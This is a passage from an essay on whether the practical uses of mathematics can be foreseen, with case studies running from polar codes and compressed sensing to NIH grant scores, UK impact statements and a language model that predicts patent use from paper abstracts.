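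The average stays at 50 percent, but after many rounds nearly half the positions are almost perfect and nearly half are almost useless. The sender puts data in the good positions and fills the bad ones with fixed values the receiver already knows. The rate then approaches the Shannon limit.

Polar codes still needed engineering work. Austin explains in *Transmitting Data with Polar Codes* that on most kinds of line it was hard to calculate which positions were good, and that decoding was at first too slow and made too many errors. Huawei (2018), the Chinese equipment maker, says it saw the codes' potential in 2010 and invested in them. In 2016 the international standards body for mobile networks chose them for 5G's control channels, which carry short instructions to phones. Huawei holds 5G patents and has reason to overstate its role, but Arıkan also credited its engineers with getting the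 codes into a standard in under ten years. Older codes had done the same job adequately in 4G, so the gain was probably modest.

Gallager and Arıkan were both trying to help engineers send data, but it was still hard to predict when their codes would be adopted. Polar codes spread faster than Gallager's codes largely because fast chips, a new standard and an interested company already existed or were on the way, which nobody could have learned from the proofs. The inventors were also unsure of their own codes. Gallager told MIT News that he had "a little bit of an inkling" of how good his were, but also suspected that they might not be. Arıkan (2015), in *On the Origin of Polar Coding*, recalls that he designed polar codes as one component of a larger scheme and found to his "pleasant surprise" that they worked without the rest of it.

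### Knowing both the theorem and the problem

In 1847 George Boole published an algebra of logic, a way to calculate with "and", "or" and "not" much as we do with numbers. Ninety years later Claude Shannon, a student at MIT, used it to design electrical circuits.

Telephone exchanges of the time contained thousands of relays, which are switches opened or closed by an electric current. Engineers arranged them mostly by experience. Shannon noticed that two switches in a row let current through only if the first and the second are closed, while two switches side by side let it through if the first or the second is closed. A circuit can therefore be written as a formula. If one path runs through switches A and B, and another runs through C and a second switch that opens and closes with A, the formula is (A and B) or (A and C). Boole's rules turn this into A and (B or C), so three switches can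 replace four. Engineers use the same algebra to design computer chips.

Shannon had met Boole's algebra in a philosophy course at the University of Michigan. At MIT he looked after a mechanical computer whose controls included about a hundred relays. Akira Nakashima in Japan and Victor Shestakov in the Soviet Union worked out similar theories in the 1930s, so engineers would probably have had the idea soon without Shannon. He was therefore not quite right when he later remarked that nobody else happened to be familiar with both fields. The American philosopher Charles Peirce had suggested in an 1886 letter that electrical switches could carry out logical operations, but hardly anyone then had a circuit complicated enough to need the idea.

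Matches between mathematical results and practical problems are easy to miss because there are so many possible pairs. Ten thousand results and ten thousand problems make 100 million pairs. Someone who knows 200 of the results and 200 of the problems can judge 40,000 pairs, or 0.04 percent of them. A mathematician who knows 2,000 of the results but none of the problems can't judge any pairs.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002 for his work in algebraic geometry, thought that recent mathematics has few applications partly because few people have a deep knowledge of both modern mathematics and a field where it might apply. *Voevodsky's Unachieved Project* (Rodin, 2020) paraphrases the 2003 lectures in which he made this argument. He said that most sciences use the calculus and probability of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and some use the algebra and logic of the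 early twentieth, but they use very little mathematics from the previous fifty years. He partly blamed computers, because a scientist who can simulate a problem has less reason to take it to a mathematician. A simpler explanation may be that mathematics often takes decades to be applied, which would always make the newest mathematics look the least useful.

Voevodsky then tried to learn both sides himself. From about 2004 to 2009 he tried to reconstruct the history of populations from their present genes, and he learned a good deal of probability and demography. In 2009 he decided that everything he had invented for the project was useless, partly because there was too little data. He later called the project "the greatest scientific failure in my life". One failure doesn't prove much, but it suggests that even a brilliant mathematician can spend years learning another field without finding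 a match. He still expected that computers would one day help people apply abstract mathematics to problems too complicated for the human brain.

### Four likely conditions, one unlikely use

Most uses require several things to go right. In 1962 someone might have said that Gallager's codes would reach ordinary telephones if chips became cheap enough, no rival code did the job better, somebody remembered the codes at the right time, and a standards committee chose them. Suppose that each of these was 70 percent likely and that they were independent. The chance of all four is then

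0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24.

Each condition will probably hold, but the use probably won't happen because it requires all four. Small disagreements about how likely each condition is also change the estimate a lot. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance of the use is 41 percent, and if each has a 60 percent chance, it is 13 percent.

In practice, such conditions are seldom independent. A boom in mobile phones would make cheap chips, interested researchers and a standards committee all more likely. If the four conditions always held or failed together, the chance of the use would be 70 percent.

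A result can also have several possible uses. If it had five, each with an independent 24 percent chance of working out, the chance that at least one would work out is about 75 percent. Enthusiasts with one use in mind are therefore likely to expect too much of it, while sceptics who find fault with every use they can think of may underrate the chance that one of them will work out. This could help explain why predictions about the usefulness of mathematics have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic.

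There is some evidence that people make both mistakes. In an experiment that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50 percent red. Most preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, although the chance of that is 48 percent. But they preferred the 50 percent bet to drawing at least one red in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance.

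### A few results have most of the value

How useful a result will be is often much harder to predict than whether it will be useful at all. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into waves of different frequencies. For a signal of about a million measurements, the direct method takes about a trillion multiplications and theirs takes roughly 20 million. The physicist Richard Garwin had pressed for a program because he wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests from vibrations in the ground. Engineers now use the method in many other areas, including mobile phones, medical scanners and oil exploration. Someone who considered only nuclear tests in 1965 would have correctly predicted that the method would be useful, but would have missed nearly all of its value.

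Returns from other kinds of innovation are similarly uneven. In 2000 the economists Frederic Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared several samples of inventions and new companies and found that the most successful tenth earned between 48 and 93 percent of the total returns. Nobody has comparable figures for theorems, but their practical value is probably at least as concentrated, since so many have none.

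Experience is a poor guide when a few results account for most of the value. Suppose that out of 1,000 results, 990 are worth nothing, nine are worth $1 million each and one is worth $10 billion. The average is about $10 million. A funder who has followed 100 of them has a 90 percent chance of having missed the $10 billion result, and would then typically estimate the average at about $9,000, more than a thousand times too low. A funder who did see it would estimate the average at about $100 million, ten times too high. Neither would have learned much about recognising the next such result, because even the second funder has seen only one example.

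### Forecasters rarely learn the outcome

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, published an article in which they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The subject must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. They give a chance of rain for tomorrow, see what happens, and do it again hundreds of times a year. When American forecasters say there is a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time.

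People who predict the uses of mathematics get slow and limited feedback. Suppose a mathematician makes one forecast a year from the age of 30, each about whether a particular theorem will find a use within 25 years. The first 25-year period ends when the mathematician is 55, and only 11 have ended by 65. If each theorem had a 5 percent chance of finding a use, the chance that none of the 11 does is 57 percent. In that case, a forecaster who always said zero would look slightly more accurate than one who correctly said 5 percent.

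The delay would matter less if people wrote their predictions down for others to check later, but they seldom do. In April 1971 coding theorists met in Florida for the now-famous "coding is dead" workshop. Ned Weldon argued there that he and his colleagues had become a small, inbred group who had lost touch with reality. Irwin Jacobs held out an integrated circuit and said that it was the future of coding. Nearly all communication systems now use error-correcting codes, so Jacobs was right. Weldon seems to have been badly wrong if he meant that all coding was finished, but Costello and Forney suggest he may have meant only that algebraic coding, the dominant style at the time, had run its course, which would have been quite a good forecast. They know of no written record of the workshop and rely on a column that one participant wrote about twenty years later, so nobody can settle what Weldon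 predicted. The participants may also have made other forecasts that nobody remembers.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Researchers who apply for grants often have to say what use their work will have. An applicant who honestly writes "perhaps a 2 percent chance" competes with others who promise a breakthrough, and the funder is unlikely to check the promises against the results 25 years later. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed about 50 senior academics in Britain and Australia about such statements, and reported in 2017 that many admitted to exaggerating or described writing them as a kind of fiction.

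People who defend a whole field have a reason to say that nobody can foresee which research will be useful, because if that is true, a government has no grounds for cutting any particular area. They can also promise that the field as a whole will produce useful results. The two claims are consistent, but they are almost impossible to test without dates and probabilities.

Mathematicians sometimes discuss funding openly. In *Math That Matters*, a conference address in Nigeria, Thron and Ali (2019) say that funding will increase if mathematics is widely seen as beneficial. Voevodsky worried that society would sooner or later ask why it should pay for work with no practical application. He also complained that funders favoured quick solutions to concrete problems, and thought that the only reasonable policy was to support curiosity and a sense of beauty. Mathematicians would benefit from that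 policy, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to look for evidence from people who would not gain from it.

### What more knowledge could change

Some of the uncertainty about Gallager's codes was mathematical, and mathematicians later removed it. Around 2001 Thomas Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke showed how to calculate how much noise very long codes of this type can withstand. With their method, Gallager could have known in 1962 that a suitable version of his codes was worth waiting for. He would still have needed a forecast of how chips would improve. Part of that forecast was available by 1971, because Gordon Moore had predicted that chips would keep improving at a rapid, steady rate. Costello and Forney think that people found it hard to grasp what a millionfold improvement would make possible.

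More knowledge could probably help most with recognition. If more people learned both a branch of mathematics and a practical field, or had better ways to search for matches, they would examine more of the 100 million pairs. But they could only search among existing problems. Boole published his algebra in 1847, 29 years before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, so nobody at the time could have looked for a use in telephone exchanges. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this limit applies to any forecast that depends on future discoveries, because predicting a discovery in full detail would require having already made it.

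Better information about the conditions for a use would give a more accurate probability, but the outcome would still be uncertain. If the true probability is 24 percent, someone who knows it exactly will still see such uses fail about three times in four. More data about typical results would do little to identify the rare ones that matter most. Keeping a record of predictions would take little effort, but it would still take decades to learn whether they were right. Ignorance is not the main cause of exaggeration, since an applicant who knew the true odds would still have a reason to overstate them.

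## Is the record as poor as the famous stories suggest?

Many of the famous stories are famous because somebody went looking for surprises. Rowlett asked historians specifically for stories of "unplanned impact" because he wanted to give researchers "a greater range of examples to call on", as he explains in The Aperiodical's *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (2011). Scientific American's *When Math(s) Turns Out To Be Useful* describes the result as the historians' "favorite examples of such historical twists". This is a sensible way to choose stories for a magazine, but the collection can't show how often mathematics turns out to be unexpectedly useful.

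### Seven surprises out of how many?

Suppose mathematicians prove 10,000 theorems and 50 turn out to be useful. If experts are good at predicting which ones, the 200 theorems they pick as promising might include 40 of the 50. If they have no skill, their 200 picks would include about one, by chance. A historian looking for seven surprising uses could choose from ten in the first case and 49 in the second. Readers would see seven good stories either way, and couldn't tell from them whether the experts had recognised 80 percent of the useful theorems or 2 percent.

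Rowlett's collection also includes uses that somebody foresaw. In it, Chris Linton describes how Joseph Fourier recognized in the early nineteenth century that sums of sine and cosine waves would be very useful for studying how heat spreads. Physicists later used the abstract theory that grew out of Fourier's work to describe quantum mechanics, which was unplanned, so his work can illustrate either good foresight or a lack of it, depending on which use is described.

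Some applications surprise mathematicians only because they didn't know the mathematics was already in use. A commenter in *The mathematical vocation* (2009), an online discussion, complains that mathematicians say there is no use for something when they mean that they don't know of one. The commenter had worked in computational chemistry and was amazed at how much graph theory and topology chemists used. In 1947, for example, the chemist Harry Wiener added up the distances, counted in bonds, between every pair of carbon atoms in a molecule. The total is 10 for butane, whose four carbon atoms form a chain, and 9 for isobutane, in which three carbon atoms are each bonded to a fourth. Wiener used such totals to help predict boiling points. Butane, which has the higher total, boils at about −0.5°C, and isobutane at about −12°C. A mathematician who thought graph theory was useless in 1950 could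 have learned otherwise from a chemist.

### Accuracy and value

Someone who calls all 10,000 theorems useless is right 99.5 percent of the time but misses all the practical value. Counting correct forecasts is misleading because it gives a theorem worth nothing the same weight as one that changes an industry. Suppose 49 of the 50 useful theorems are worth $1 million each and the other is worth $951 million, for a total of $1 billion.

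| Forecaster | Theorems picked | Useful ones among them | Correct forecasts | Share of value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 0 | 0 | 99.5% | 0% |
| Finds many small uses | 200 | 40 | 98.3% | 4% |
| Finds only the largest use | 200 | 1 | 97.5% | 95.1% |

Ranking the forecasters by how much of the value they found reverses the order. But a forecaster who called every theorem useful would find all of it, so this measure makes sense only if the number of picks is limited. The measure also depends heavily on luck. Someone who picks 200 theorems at random has a 2 percent chance of including the most valuable one, so if 50 people did this, we should expect about one of them to find it and look skilled.

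Experts could therefore be right nearly every time they dismiss a theorem, and most of the value could still come from theorems they dismissed. The famous stories make the second claim feel true, but nobody has measured it.

### Could an intelligent observer have known?

In *The Value of Theoretical Research*, a 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano argues that useful mathematics is less surprising than people think. He had often defended his plans to do research in pure mathematics, and later in theoretical computer science, by saying that nobody can predict which mathematics will matter, but he now rejects that defence. He argues that in calculus, differential equations, statistics, functional analysis, linear algebra, group theory and numerical methods, the results that matter today all came after an intelligent observer could have appreciated their usefulness. He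 sees little evidence that developing mathematics for its own sake works better than waiting until somebody needs it.

A commenter called komponisto replied that this was "simply untrue", unless Christiano had added "a dose of hindsight bias", the tendency to think an outcome was easy to predict once we know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in experiments published in 1975, in which people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war. Those who learned how it ended thought that ending had been more likely, even when asked to answer as if they did not know.

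Calculus became the test case. Komponisto doubted that even the most imaginative of Newton's colleagues at Cambridge could have predicted its future importance, since people then regarded the study of orbits as idle speculation. Christiano answered that Newton and Leibniz developed calculus to describe the world, including the motion of everyday objects, and that an intelligent observer would hardly doubt the importance of doing so.

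The history of the period mostly supports Christiano's view that people could foresee some use. In 1615 Kepler published a book on the volumes of wine barrels, using methods that anticipated calculus. Charles II founded the Royal Observatory at Greenwich in 1675 to help sailors find their longitude, and Newton later tried to predict the Moon's position accurately enough for that purpose. But komponisto was talking about the "true extent" of calculus's importance, and nobody in 1690 foresaw electrical engineering or mathematical economics.

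Komponisto pointed out that group theory began with attempts to find a formula for solving fifth-degree equations, which had no practical purpose because the formulas for third- and fourth-degree equations were already too complicated to use. Christiano conceded the point about its origin but thought that most of finite group theory had almost no practical importance anyway. That seems too strong, given that Rejewski used the theory of permutations against Enigma.

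Christiano's list also has a selection problem, because it contains only subjects that succeeded. An intelligent observer in 1870 could have seen that knot theory would be useful to chemists if Kelvin's theory of atoms was right, which it was not. A fair test of such an observer has to include subjects that looked useful and failed, and it should rely on what people wrote at the time instead of what we now think they could have seen.

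### Is mathematics too interconnected to prune?

Gowers replies to a more modest sceptic, an imagined finance minister who accepts that nobody can predict which areas of mathematics will be most useful but still hopes to cut those least likely to be useful. Gowers argues that mathematics is too interconnected for this to be safe. People who work on a hard practical problem borrow tools from many parts of mathematics and don't know in advance which ones they will need. He compares mathematics to an encyclopaedia full of cross-references, which would suffer if someone removed the entries that nobody looks up.

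His main example is a chain of results that leads from prime numbers to physics.

1. The primes 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 go up in equal steps. Mathematicians wanted to know whether such sequences of primes can have any length, and asked the same question about other sets of numbers. Endre Szemerédi proved in the 1970s that every reasonably dense set contains sequences of every length. (Primes are too sparse for his theorem, but Ben Green and Terence Tao proved the same for them in 2004.)
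2. Gowers found a new proof of Szemerédi's theorem, for which he had to improve a result about sums. Adding pairs of numbers from {1, 2, 4, 6} gives only nine different totals, but including 23 and 29 in the set raises this to 20. The result gives a condition under which a set must contain a large part with few different totals.
3. Jean Bourgain adapted Gowers's proof of that result to the Kakeya problem. One version asks how many thin pieces a pyramid must be cut into before they can slide over one another and fill only a small volume.
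4. The Kakeya problem is closely related to questions about the equations that physicists use for waves, heat and fluids.

This argument is weak because a chain of related problems does not make its two ends relevant to each other. Each link connects part of one area to part of the next, and consecutive links may involve different parts of the area they share. Bourgain used Gowers's method for handling sums, which is not specifically about primes. At the other end of the chain, mathematicians often ask whether an equation has a solution, while an engineer usually wants numbers from a computer. In the LessWrong debate, the commenter Douglas_Knight had heard that physicists don't care whether the equations for fluids always have smooth solutions, because "water flows, and that is good enough for them". Gowers concedes that the connection becomes "somewhat tenuous" after two or three links,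 and he does not say that this work on primes has affected daily life.

The argument depends on how many chains of influence lead from an area to something practical, and on how strong their links are. To use invented numbers, if an advance in one area had a one in ten chance of helping the next, the chance that its influence would pass through four links would be one in 10,000, the level at which the minister wanted to cut. But if there were 1,000 independent chains of this kind, the chance that at least one would work would be about 10 percent. Gowers shows that mathematics has many links, but not how strong they are. Even strong links would not make work on primes an efficient way to help physicists, who might gain more if the same people studied the equations of physics directly.

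Gowers gives a more direct example, exam timetabling. Each exam paper is a dot, and a line joins two dots if any candidate is taking both papers. Scheduling the exams in three sessions is then the network-colouring problem with three colours. The puzzle and the practical problem are identical, so no chain is involved.

People also carry ideas between areas. Tao, who worked on the primes and the Kakeya problem, helped prove one of the founding theorems of compressed sensing, a method that has made medical scans faster.

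### Two uses that people foresaw

The Kalman filter is an example of mathematics that was expected to be useful. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published a method for estimating a changing quantity, such as a spacecraft's position, from imperfect measurements. He presented it as a way to solve problems in communication and control.

Suppose a computer predicts that a spacecraft has travelled 100 km, and the average squared error of such predictions is 4. An instrument then measures 106 km, with an average squared error of 2. The filter moves the estimate 4/(4 + 2), or two-thirds, of the way towards the measurement, to 104 km. The average squared error falls to (4 × 2)/(4 + 2), or about 1.3, which is lower than that of either source alone. The computer then predicts the next position and repeats the process. It needs to store only the latest estimate and its uncertainty, which made the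 method practical on the small computers of the 1960s.

Stanley Schmidt, a NASA engineer, was looking for a way to navigate to the Moon when he learned of Kálmán's filter in 1960. He adapted it to curved paths, and Apollo spacecraft used a form of it from 1968. Satellite navigation receivers now use such filters too, though their spread to phones would have been hard to foresee in 1960.

Compressed sensing is closer to pure mathematics, and its supporters left a better record of what they expected. It is particularly useful for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). As *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) explains, an MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, each of which gives the strength of one pattern of stripes across the image. A computer can calculate the image exactly from all the frequencies, but measuring them takes time. Patients have to keep still throughout and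 sometimes hold their breath, so shorter scans can be "a pretty big deal", as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) notes.

If the scanner skips most of the frequencies, many different images fit the remaining measurements. Compressed sensing chooses among them by assuming that most of the true image's values are zero when it is written in a suitable form. A small example has two unknown values, x and y, and one measurement, x + 2y = 4. Minimizing x² + y² gives x = 0.8 and y = 1.6, while minimizing |x| + |y| gives x = 0 and y = 2. The second rule tends to produce zeros, and a computer can apply it quickly even to a large image. It would be wrong here if the true values were x = 4 and y = 0, so the method needs conditions that make such mistakes very unlikely.

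Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004) supplied such conditions in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*. They began with a simplified problem from medical imaging, measuring a test image's frequencies along only 22 lines. The usual method set the missing frequencies to zero and produced a severely flawed image. They instead chose the image with the least total change between neighbouring points, and recovered the original exactly. They then proved that a similar method almost always works for signals with few nonzero values, if the measured frequencies are chosen at random.

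The researchers were already predicting a medical use. *Signal recovery from random projections* (2005) briefly discusses medical imaging. In May 2005 the NSF began a three-year grant of about $300,000 to the California Institute of Technology for this work. The grant abstract, reproduced in the grant database Grantome, says the method would allow MRI "speeds far beyond those offered by current technologies" and names images of blood vessels as the first application. This forecast gives no probability and no date except the end of the grant, but it specifies a kind of use, and the applicants made it before any hospital had the technology.

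It came true fairly quickly. Donoho (2017) reports in *From Blackboard to Bedside* that by 2009 doctors at Stanford had cut some children's scans from 8 minutes to 70 seconds while keeping the images good enough for diagnosis. In 2017 American regulators approved two commercial systems, Siemens's for films of the beating heart and General Electric's for three-dimensional images. Donoho, a Stanford statistician who helped found the field, was speaking to Congress in support of research funding, and the American Mathematical Society says that both companies license his patents. He therefore had reasons to make the story sound impressive, but the approvals are a matter of record.

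Other forecasts about compressed sensing did less well. *Compressive sensing* (2008) also listed new analogue-to-digital converters and a digital camera with a single light detector. The camera uses mirrors to combine light from many randomly chosen parts of a scene, then reconstructs the picture from a series of these mixtures. It works, but phones don't need it because ordinary camera sensors are so cheap. It makes more sense for infrared light, where detectors cost more.

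Even in this case, some of the mathematics had an unplanned use. Donoho connects compressed sensing to an old geometry question about how likely a random slice through space is to hit a cone. In three dimensions, the answer depends on the area of a triangle drawn on a sphere. If the sphere has radius 1, that area is the sum of the triangle's angles minus π, so a triangle with three right angles has area π/2, or one-eighth of the sphere. Harold Ruben extended this formula to higher dimensions in the 1960s, and Branko Grünbaum developed formulas for the slices. About forty years later, Donoho and Jared Tanner used this work to calculate how many measurements compressed sensing needs. The people who developed compressed sensing foresaw its use in scanners, but Ruben and Grünbaum could hardly have done so.

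### Would somebody have produced it when needed?

*The virtue of useless maths*, a blog post about Rowlett's collection, asks whether applications would have led people to develop the mathematics if it had not already existed. Sometimes they clearly would have. Cormack worked out the mathematics of CT scanning himself because he didn't know of Radon's paper. Peter Swerling developed a method similar to Kálmán's to track satellites and published it in 1959.

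Compressed sensing is harder to judge. Fadil Santosa and William Symes had described its basic idea in 1986. Donoho says that a few MRI researchers had already achieved impressive speeds by experiment, but that others doubted these results would carry over to other scans until the theorems persuaded them. Compact's *How to reform science funding* disagrees, and classes Candes and Tao's joint work as "theory for theory's sake" that contributes little or nothing to the technology.

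The mathematics gives both sides some support. For an image with a million points and 100,000 frequency measurements, the explicit constant in the 2004 theorem guarantees success only if no more than about 120 points are nonzero. In tests on much smaller signals, the method succeeded over 90 percent of the time when there were at most an eighth as many nonzero values as measurements. At that ratio, the image could have 12,500 nonzero points. So the original guarantee was far too weak to cover a realistic scan, and engineers had to rely on experiments. Donoho also acknowledges gaps between theory and practice in *Compressed Sensing*. But Candes and colleagues had started from a puzzling result in medical imaging, so "theory for theory's sake" is a poor description of their work. Their theorem probably led to faster scans sooner by drawing attention to the method, though it is hard to guess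 how many years sooner.

Mathematics that somebody would eventually have produced anyway can still have a large counterfactual value, because even a short delay can matter. Donoho says that Americans have 40 million MRI scans a year. If a faster method saved ten minutes on a tenth of them, each year of delay in developing it would waste about 670,000 hours of scanner time.

Cryptography also gives mixed evidence. JoshuaZ, a number theorist in the LessWrong debate, thought that RSA would have been easy to explain to a mathematician in the early 1800s. He also pointed out that factoring methods improved dramatically in the years after RSA, which suggests that mathematicians can respond quickly to a practical need. But two of the main new methods used elliptic curves and algebraic number theory, which others had developed long before, so for these, mathematicians produced only the last step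 in response to the need.

Christiano argued that cryptography would have managed without most number theory because lattice-based systems can do the same job, and their forerunners appeared around the same time as RSA. Engineers are now adopting lattice systems, which strengthens his point. However, not all the substitutes were ready, since Adi Shamir broke the basic version of one early alternative, the Merkle–Hellman system, in 1982. Lattices also have a long history in number theory, where Hermann Minkowski made them a central tool in the 1890s.

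Another commenter, sark, asked for practical uses that would have been impossible without earlier pure mathematics. JoshuaZ suggested general relativity, because Einstein would probably have struggled to develop the geometry alone, but added that others might have done it for him once they saw his basic theory. Nobody in the exchange produced a case that clearly met sark's standard. Rowlett claims in The Aperiodical that the advances behind modern uses of topology would not have happened if researchers had needed to justify their impact first. That may be true, but a list of uses can't establish it, because people might have worked out the same mathematics later, when they needed it.

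### What foresight is still possible?

The 2005 grant abstract is only one example, but it is enough to refute the claim that nobody can foresee a use for new mathematics. Hardy's mistake about his own work, which geneticists still use, shows that even a great mathematician can misjudge what will stay useless. We can't tell from either example how often such forecasts succeed. The Kalman filter and compressed sensing are also a selected sample, since people remember them because they worked.

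The two cases suggest when foresight is most realistic. In both, people already had the problem, the machines existed or were on the way, and somebody understood both the mathematics and the need. Michael Lustig, who did much of the early work on MRI at Stanford, had an office less than a hundred yards from the statistics department and about three hundred from a medical scanner. Under such conditions, it can be reasonable to predict some use within ten or fifteen years, although Gallager's codes also had an obvious purpose and took more than thirty.

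It is much harder to name a use several decades ahead for a theorem that addresses no existing practical problem, and none of the cases here includes a successful forecast of that kind. People might still have a weaker skill, such as ranking a thousand theorems so that the top hundred contain more than their share of the useful ones. Famous stories can't show whether anyone can do this. To find out, someone would have to check a large set of old forecasts, including the forgotten ones, against what happened.

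## Can reviewers, funders or trained models predict use?

The best tests of how well research outcomes can be predicted come from medicine, where funders score thousands of proposals a year and anyone can look up what the funded projects produced. Mathematics has much less evidence, mainly some British experience with asking applicants about impact and one attempt to predict patents from the text of papers.

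### Reviewers' scores in medicine

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has panels of scientists judge applications on scientific and technical merit. One to three reviewers read each application closely, and the panel drops the weaker 40 to 50 percent without discussion. Members discuss and score the rest, and the NIH converts each application's average score into a percentile, with 0 as the best. It then funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out.

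In 2015 two economists compared these percentiles with the results of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited one of its papers. They left out rejected applications because a rejected project may achieve little only because it lacked money.

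Panels might give good scores only because they recognise famous applicants. The economists therefore compared grants from the same field and year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and university. Grants with scores about 10 points worse still had 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers, 22 percent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 percent of their year, and 14 percent fewer patents. So the reviewers knew something that isn't on a CV, and it helped to predict patents even though their task was to judge the science.

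Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data to ask the harder question of whether the scores could pick out the most productive projects among applications that were all good. They looked only at the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything with a worse score.

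They measured this with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half, with a tie counting as 0.5. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The NIH scores gave 0.54. They accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in productivity, and 17 percent of the grants with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations.

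These results are compatible. In the sample that Fang and colleagues used, each extra point went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so grants 10 points apart differed by nearly 100 citations on average. But the standard deviation across all the grants in the original data was 574 citations, so even a 10-point gap is weak evidence about which of two particular grants will be cited more. A funder who hands out thousands of grants probably gains something by following the scores, though an applicant who misses the cutoff by two points could easily have produced more-cited work than one who was funded.

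Neither analysis included any mathematics beyond what medical researchers use. Medical proposals usually start with an intended use, and many of their results appear within a few years. If experts can barely rank good proposals under those conditions, they probably can't rank theorems by their use in 2070. A panel of mathematicians may well be good at recognising strong mathematics, but that is a different skill from predicting its use.

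### Asking applicants about impact

From 2009 the British research councils asked applicants themselves to describe the likely benefits of their work. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants wrote an "Impact Summary" of up to 4,000 characters, describing who outside academia would benefit and how, and a two-page "Pathways to Impact", setting out plans for reaching them.

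Before assessments of economic impact began, the Council for the Mathematical Sciences told the research councils in *The Effectiveness and Efficiency of Peer Review* (2007) that such assessment was "neither feasible nor desirable" in mathematics. It asked whether a reviewer of Radon's paper in 1917 would have realised that it was the birth of X-ray tomography. The reviewer surely would not have, but the inventors of CT did not use the paper, so the example doesn't show that failing to foresee a use does much harm.

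The Council accepted that funders could steer money towards whole areas that mattered to the economy, but it objected to ranking ordinary proposals on the same basis. Rowlett cites a warning in a 2010 international review of British mathematics that even the most theoretical ideas can turn out to be useful "several decades after their appearance".

*Slightly dirty maths* (Meagher and Martin, 2017) reports that mathematicians were particularly hostile to the requirement. But it also cites a 2015 survey in which 30 percent of British academics in physics and mathematics called their research applied and 29 percent called it basic research inspired by a use, while 39 percent described it as mainly basic. Many applicants could therefore probably have named a likely user without much trouble.

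The councils dropped both documents on 1 March 2020. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council told its reviewers that the change was meant to simplify bureaucracy, since applicants now thought about impact anyway (EPSRC, 2020). It did not say that the predictions had failed. Reviewers still had to judge whether a project's approach to achieving impact was appropriate, but as part of the project's overall quality. Two years later, Research Professional News (2022) reported that the councils' parent body was again consulting on the role of impact in proposals.

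The statements were not proper forecasts, because applicants had to provide a plan and a list of beneficiaries but not a probability or a date. An applicant could write an excellent plan for telling engineers about a theorem even if no engineer would ever need it.

Researchers have nevertheless compared some of these statements with what happened. British universities submit case studies of their impact to the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps to decide their funding. *How unpredictable is research impact?* matched case studies with the grants behind them. In 76 percent of 209 pairs, the impact that the university claimed was in line with what the applicant had anticipated. A Research Impact Canada commentary with the same title points out that this comparison could not have been done elsewhere.

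That is encouraging, given how many academics admit to exaggerating in such statements. But like Project Hindsight and TRACES, the comparison started from successes, so it can't show how many promises came true. Suppose 1,000 applicants each promised a benefit and 50 projects produced one. If the benefit matched the promise in 38 of those 50, agreement would be 76 percent, but only 3.8 percent of the promises would have come true. Vague promises would also match more easily than specific ones.

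In just over half the cases, researchers had worked with the eventual users. This probably made prediction much easier, as it did for compressed sensing.

Meagher and Martin analysed 209 case studies from mathematics departments (the same number by coincidence) to find out how the impacts had come about, so they did not check them against old applications. They found that long-term relationships with users were particularly important, although the case studies seldom mentioned how the mathematics had reached anyone. The 76 percent may therefore be a poor guide to mathematics.

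In *How to evaluate ex ante impact of funding proposals?*, Ma, Luo and colleagues studied reviews of impact statements for Science Foundation Ireland and found that reviewers favoured short-term, tangible benefits, especially commercial ones. Such reviewers would tend to mark down a mathematician who honestly wrote that any use was probably thirty years away.

### Predicting patents from abstracts

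In *Measuring the commercial potential of science*, Masclans, Hasan and Cohen (2025) trained language models to predict from a paper's abstract alone whether companies would use the paper. They counted a paper as used if a patent cited it and the owner later renewed the patent. Owners of American patents have to pay a fee about every four years to keep them, so a renewal suggests that the owner still expects to profit.

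A test like this is worthless if the model's training data includes information from after the date of the prediction. A model trained on data showing which papers from 2010 ended up in patents, for example, could appear to predict those outcomes. Masclans and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2020, using only information available by then.

1. They took papers published between 2006 and 2015. Later papers would not have had time to appear in a patent that came up for renewal.
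2. They checked whether a patent had cited each paper and been renewed by the end of 2019.
3. They picked 10,000 papers that passed this check and 10,000 that did not, and used most of them to train the model to tell the two groups apart.
4. They used the model to score papers published in 2020.

Information about later successes could still have leaked into the models through SciBERT, the language model they were built on. SciBERT was trained on scientific papers from before about 2018, so it might have associated a topic from 2010 with successes that came later. But the models did about as well for papers published after SciBERT's training as for earlier ones, so any leak probably did not matter much.

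On papers held back from training, the models had an average AUROC (the same measure as Fang and colleagues' AUC) of 0.82. Given one paper linked to a renewed patent and one that wasn't, a model ranked them correctly 82 percent of the time. The models had a much easier task than the NIH panels, whose AUC was 0.54, because Fang and colleagues were comparing medical projects that had all scored well. Much of the models' 0.82 could come from learning that companies use more cancer research than astronomy.

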